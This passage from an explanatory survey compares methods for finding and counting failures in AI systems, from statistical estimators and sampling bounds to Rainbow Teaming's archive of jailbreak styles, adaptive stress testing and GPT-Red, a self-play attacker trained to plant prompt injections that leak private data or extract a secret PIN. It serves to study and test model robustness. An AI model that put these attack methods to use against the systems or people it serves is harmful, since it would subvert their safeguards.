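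If the selection probabilities stay fixed and the budget is small relative to the pool, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(1/n) × ((1/N²) Σᵢ yᵢ²/qᵢ − R²)

where R is the true rate and the sum covers the whole pool. A failure with a very small qᵢ therefore adds a lot of variance. The variance would be zero if each probability were proportional to the input's score, but the tester doesn't know the scores in advance.

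Kossen and colleagues use the surrogate's predicted score instead and give every input a minimum probability of selection to limit the weights. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) point out that the square root of the expected squared score is a better choice. For pass/fail scores, this is the square root of the predicted probability of failure. An input with a 64% chance of failing is then eight times as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance, instead of 64 times. This also limits the damage when the surrogate wrongly predicts that an input is safe.

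Unlike Bayesian quadrature, the LURE estimator stays unbiased when the surrogate is wrong, but its variance can grow. Kossen and colleagues later warned that if the early sampling probabilities are badly chosen, the resulting weights can keep the variance high for the rest of the search.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used LURE to estimate the average loss of language models on classification tasks. LURE typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. In one case it failed because the selection rule favoured examples with wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the target had the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. LURE corrects for how the search chose its inputs, but not for errors in the scores.

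Berrada and colleagues also estimate LURE's error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted scores. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. Resampling would work less well for rare failures. In the earlier example with 30 outside queries, 97% of runs contain no failure from outside the suspicious group, so resampling those runs would miss the main source of error.

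Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add a way to combine a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. A tester who has already run the target on the whole pool could use an automated scorer on every output and have people label a sample. The method adjusts each human label yₘ to

yₘ − λ(sₘ − S)

before applying LURE's weights, where sₘ is the scorer's verdict, S is its average over the pool, and λ is a number that the tester chooses. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With the scorer from the first example and a random sample, the best λ is 0.31, which reduces the variance by 27%. Setting λ to 1 would double the variance, because the scorer's false flags add too much noise. The published tests used image and tabular data, not language models.

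### When a search finds no failures

If n random queries produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures when the failure rate is p, to 5% and solving for p, using ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For 300 queries, the bound is about 1%. This assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it misses 23.6% of them, as the judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* did, the bound rises to about 3.9/n, or 1.3% for 300 queries.

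Finding no failures in 300 guided queries gives no such bound. The formula requires every query to have the same chance p of failing, but the surrogate's predictions guided the choice of queries. If all the failures lie in a region that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe, the search may find none, whether there are 10 or 5,000. LURE does not help, because the weighted average of 300 zero scores is zero, and so is the error estimated by resampling them.

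A tester who wants an upper bound on the failure rate can reserve some queries for random sampling. As with the cleared driving scenarios, if about 60 random queries produce no failures, the upper bound is 5% with 95% confidence, regardless of the results of the other 240 queries.

### One failure in different words

A varied set of test inputs can expose only one mistake. Suppose a chatbot wrongly treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and the search finds these three questions:

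- "Is 2100 a leap year?"
- "How long was February 1900?"
- "Which date followed 28/2/1800?"

The three prompts have no words in common, so their Self-BLEU is 0, the best possible score for variety. Yet they all expose the same mistake, and correcting the chatbot's rule for century years would fix all three. "Is 2100 a leap year?" and "Is 2100 a prime number?" have a Self-BLEU of 55, although the chatbot could get them wrong for unrelated reasons.

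Sentence embeddings might show that the three questions concern dates, but not that the answers share a cause. Spread and Margin J have the same limit, because they measure distances between inputs and differences between scores. A developer can test for a shared cause by repairing one failure and rerunning the others. If the others disappear too, they were probably all one failure.

### Random outputs and changing targets

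The success rate of an attack depends on how many replies the tester draws for each prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of prompts, compared with 31% for an older attack. The study took the best of 392 replies per prompt for Generation Exploitation but drew only one per prompt for the older attack. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

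When asked the same harmful questions 50 times each without any attack, Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, gave at least one reply that counted as a success for 83% of the questions. The best attack in an earlier study reached 88%, though with a different judge.

The average failure rate for single replies doesn't show how many prompts will produce a failure over repeated tries. Suppose two prompts cause failures in 40% and 0% of replies under one setting, and in 20% each under another. The average is 20% under both settings, but with 49 replies per prompt, the first setting almost always produces a failure on one prompt and the second almost always produces failures on both. A report therefore needs to state the number of replies per prompt, and ideally how often each failure recurs when the tester reruns the prompt. A prompt that causes a failure in 1% of runs will cause none in ten reruns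 about 90% of the time.

The target can also change during a search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. After an update, the surrogate still relies on scores from the old version, and a LURE estimate that combines scores from both versions does not describe either one.

A tester can watch for updates by regularly rerunning a fixed set of inputs. If an input that used to fail 30% of the time passes 20 times in a row, this is unlikely to be chance, because it would happen only 0.08% of the time if the failure rate hadn't changed. The set should include inputs that used to pass as well as known failures. If the developer has repaired only the reported failures, rerunning just those would make the whole target look fixed.

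### Possible inputs and the inputs people send

LURE estimates the failure rate over the pool, which may differ greatly from the rate in use. Huang and colleagues define the quantity to be estimated as an average over a test distribution p(x), which gives the probability of each input. If 1% of a pool fails but users send each failing input a hundredth as often as each of the others, about 0.01% of their messages cause a failure. A tester who knows these probabilities can weight each result by p(x) divided by the input's chance of selection. Failures on inputs that the search has edited are harder to weight, because ordinary users may never send those inputs, though an attacker could.

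A pool can also contain prompts that a model is allowed to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported attack success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of the answers it counted as successes may have been acceptable.

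## Search without a fitted surrogate

A surrogate is one way to use past queries when choosing the next one. Other methods keep a list of prompts that worked, an archive of attacks sorted by type, a tree of past simulations, or the weights of a trained attacking model.

### Test cases written by a language model

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write questions for another. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. A smaller classifier scored the replies for offensiveness. They compared four ways of writing the questions:

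1. *Zero-shot.* Gopher continues a list of questions to ask someone. Nothing carries over from one query to the next. Of 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew offensive replies.
2. *Few-shot.* The instructions include five of those questions as examples. The chance of choosing a question is proportional to exp(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1.
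3. *Supervised learning.* Gopher trains on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies.
4. *Reinforcement learning.* The model from step 3 trains further, with a reward of −log(1 − r) for each question. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits repetition.

With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model kept generating variations of one that worked. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid workers had written to provoke chatbots. At most 19% of the model's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of the workers' questions.

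Zero-shot writing finds the fewest failures per query but is the only one of the four methods that supports a simple bound on the failure rate. Its questions are random draws from a fixed distribution, so the 3/n rule applies. If none of the 500,000 questions had caused a failure, the failure rate on such questions would be below 0.0006% with 95% confidence, assuming a perfect scorer.

### An archive of varied attacks

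Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, keep one prompt for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. The archive therefore has 100 cells. After filling it with first attempts, the search repeats these steps:

1. *Pick a prompt* at random from the archive, and a different cell for its new version. Cells with low scores are more likely. (The printed formula favours high scores, apparently because it lacks a minus sign.)
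2. *Rewrite the prompt* with a language model, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style.
3. *Discard near-copies* of the original prompt.
4. *Query the target.*
5. *Compare replies.* A judge model compares the new reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt, several times and in both orders. The prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

Moving prompts between cells helps because an attack that works in one category often needs only small changes to work in another. A version of the method for trivia questions filled 97% of the archive, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch.

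After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified 92% of the archive's prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These percentages cover only the final 100 prompts, so they can't be compared with the 39.1% of queries that caused failures in Bayesian red teaming. Most experiments rewrote 16 or 32 prompts per round, and step 3 discarded about 24% of them. A run therefore made roughly 24,000 to 49,000 queries, or about 260 to 530 for each successful prompt in the final archive. The search also found many other successful prompts that it later replaced.

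*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the method for keeping only one prompt per cell and for its inefficient pairwise comparisons. But the comparisons make the scorer harder to exploit. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced them with a numerical score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, the search found more successful prompts according to Llama Guard but fewer according to GPT-4. The search also stopped improving once the score reached its maximum. A surrogate has the same weakness, because it needs a numerical score.

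They then trained Llama 2 7B to refuse prompts from 12 archives. Its failure rate on three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model still filled 39% of its archive with successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues reported more generally in 2025 that adaptive attacks defeated defences that had passed fixed tests.

### Reinforcement learning in simulators

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the likeliest way for a simulated system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. At each time step, the search picks a disturbance, such as a change in the wind, and receives a reward:

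- log p(x | s) during the run, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d measures how far it was from one
- a constant R if the run ends in a failure

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward favours likely failures. Suppose one collision needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1%, and another needs three disturbances with a probability of 10% each. Their log terms are −4.6 and −6.9, so the first, which is ten times as likely, scores higher. R must be large enough for collisions to score higher than misses. If R is zero and d is in metres, an uneventful run that misses a collision by 4 metres scores about −4, which is more than either collision.

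The simulator may hide its internal state, so the search controls only its *random seeds*, the numbers that determine its random draws. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run. The version that uses *Monte Carlo tree search* works as follows:

1. *Follow the tree.* At each step, choose the seed with the highest average reward plus a bonus for seeds with few tries, much like ProEval's rule for choosing topics.
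2. *Add new seeds slowly.* After N visits to a point, the tree may hold about kN^α seeds there. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, 100 visits allow ten.
3. *Finish the run* with random seeds after reaching a new point.
4. *Update the averages* along the path and save the best run so far.

Other algorithms can replace the tree. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the same loop with a method that trains a policy for choosing disturbances. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) also lists Go-Explore, another reinforcement-learning method.

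Once the search finds a failure, it looks only for a more likely one, so it is poorly suited to mapping a failure set. A variant runs two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it to find situations in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. The same idea could show whether an update to an AI system has introduced new failures.

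### Attackers trained by self-play

In *self-play*, an attacking model and its targets train against each other. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained this way, mainly to find *prompt injections*. These are instructions that an attacker places in a message, web page or file to make an AI model disobey its developer or user. Each round of training has five steps:

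1. *Set up a task.* Choose a defender model, a place for the attack, such as the body of an email, and a goal, such as leaking private data.
2. *Test drafts.* GPT-Red, which began as a copy of GPT-5.5, tries attacks on the defender and sees how it responds.
3. *Check the final attack.* An attack that changes anything a real attacker could not control earns nothing.
4. *Run the defender.* GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and completing its original task.
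5. *Update both models.*

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks. Training against several defenders made its attacks more varied, because the defenders had different weaknesses.

GPT-Red can also learn from its earlier drafts within a task. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker without self-play training succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts. In one example, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible numbers into groups, which shows that a trained attacker can choose informative queries without a surrogate or an acquisition rule.

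OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*, compares the attacker of that name with people on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did much better when it could test drafts on the target. Testing drafts therefore probably explains part of GPT-Red's lead over people. Self-play training also helped, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries.

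The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models, which may have included GPT-5.1. Its lead could be smaller against another company's model. In a separate test, it attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model but give no absolute figure for the computation used. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outside testers can't use it.

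OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message. It did less well on injections hidden in emails, web pages and other content when the attacks or scenarios were unlike those in its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of them.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

If a query costs c and unguided testing has a failure rate of p₀, each failure costs c/p₀ on average. A surrogate that adds s to the cost of each query and raises the failure rate to p₁ changes the cost per failure to (c + s)/p₁. This is a saving if

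s/c < p₁/p₀ − 1

In the earlier example of a chatbot that answers in 2 seconds and a surrogate that takes 20 to choose each query, s/c is 10. On the Bloom pool, guided selection raised the failure rate from 0.8% to 10.3%. The right-hand side is 11.9, so the surrogate would reduce the average time per failure from 250 seconds to 214. On the BAD pool, the rate rose from 25.2% to 50.2%. The right-hand side is only 1, so the surrogate would increase the average time per failure from 8 seconds to 44. In practice, selection in Bayesian red teaming took at most about half a second per query, fast enough to save time on both pools.

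Near-duplicate failures weaken the case for a surrogate. If half of the guided failures on Bloom were near-duplicates and the random ones were all distinct, the right-hand side would fall to 5.4, and a 20-second selection step would no longer be worthwhile.

For an agent that runs for an hour, spending 20 seconds choosing each run adds only 0.6% to the total time. The surrogate would make up for that time if it raised the failure rate from 1% to just over 1.006%. The harder problem is learning enough from so few runs to improve the search. Suppose a tester can do only 50 runs, of which the first 20 are random. If the surrogate raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% in the other 30, the tester will find 1.7 failures on average instead of 0.5. If it learns nothing useful, choosing those 30 runs wastes only ten minutes of computing.

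Setting up the search may cost more. Fifty hours of engineering spread over 50 runs adds an hour to each. If an hour of engineering costs as much as an hour of running the agent, s/c rises to about 1, and the surrogate must double the failure rate to break even. Guided search also takes longer. With enough computers, 50 random runs can all finish in an hour, while one batch of 20 followed by six guided batches of five takes at least seven hours.

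The same condition applies to the other methods, which can have higher overheads. For each batch of queries to the target, Rainbow Teaming usually makes two batches of calls to the model that rewrites prompts and four to the judge. Both are 70-billion-parameter models. If compute is proportional to model size and all calls are equally long, s/c is 60 for a 7-billion-parameter target. The real ratio is probably lower because the judge's answers are short, and it would be much lower for a larger target.

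GPT-Red's main cost is its initial training. A company that tests many models can spread this cost across them, but the expense would be hard to justify for a single evaluation.

### Comparing the approaches

| Method | What it keeps | Use on a new target | Coverage | Multi-turn tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted surrogate | scores and a model that predicts them | old scores can supply the prior | the chosen pool or input space | needs a way to compare whole conversations |
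| Language-model writer | nothing, examples or model weights | rerun old questions or write more | broad at first, often narrower after training | can write whole dialogues |
| Rainbow Teaming | the best prompt for each cell | rerun the archive or use it as a starting point | only the named categories and styles | main tests used single messages |
| Adaptive stress testing | a tree or a trained policy | can compare two systems directly | mainly the likeliest failure | designed for sequences of steps |
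| Self-play attacker | model weights, plus drafts within a task | can adapt its attacks to the new target | varied if trained on several defenders | possible, but GPT-Red had less training on them |

How well saved prompts work on other models depends strongly on which model they were first developed against. Rainbow Teaming's prompts for Llama 2 7B worked 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, but its prompts for Mistral worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2. A prompt counted as successful if any of four replies was harmful. For testers who plan to reuse an archive, it is better to build it on the most resistant model available. GPT-Red's attacks also did not always transfer between defenders, but GPT-Red can generate new ones for each target.

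Rainbow Teaming's results are the easiest to interpret, because the grid shows which combinations of risk and style cause failures. But its categories are fixed in advance, so the grid has no cell for a kind of failure nobody anticipated. A surrogate's length scales can show which inputs affect the score, but this is informative only if the inputs have a clear meaning, such as a car's speed. The seeds from adaptive stress testing mean nothing by themselves, but replaying them shows exactly how the failure happened. GPT-Red's attacks are readable, but inspecting its weights does not show why it generated them.

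In multi-turn tests, adaptive stress testing treats each step as a separate choice, so it can learn that an early step made a later failure more likely. A surrogate that gives a whole conversation one score cannot easily do this. To use tree search on a chatbot, a tester could return to an earlier point by resending the conversation up to that point. An agent that has changed files or sent messages is harder to rewind, because the tester must also restore its environment.

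Little direct evidence shows which approach finds the most failures for the same budget. Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, which uses a language model to revise an attack on one harmful request at a time. Llama Guard classified 66 Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, covering 41 harmful behaviours, and 14 PAIR prompts, covering 11. A stricter classifier counted only eight for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR. The comparison did not equalise computation, and Rainbow Teaming needs far more. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people and with GPT-5.5. Neither paper compares its method with a fitted surrogate under an equal budget.

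The closest comparison is between Bayesian red teaming and a fine-tuned test writer, and both attacked chatbots that are now obsolete. Huang and colleagues compared guided anchors with random ones, using the same question writer for both, so their results do not show whether a surrogate would outperform an archive or a trained attacker.
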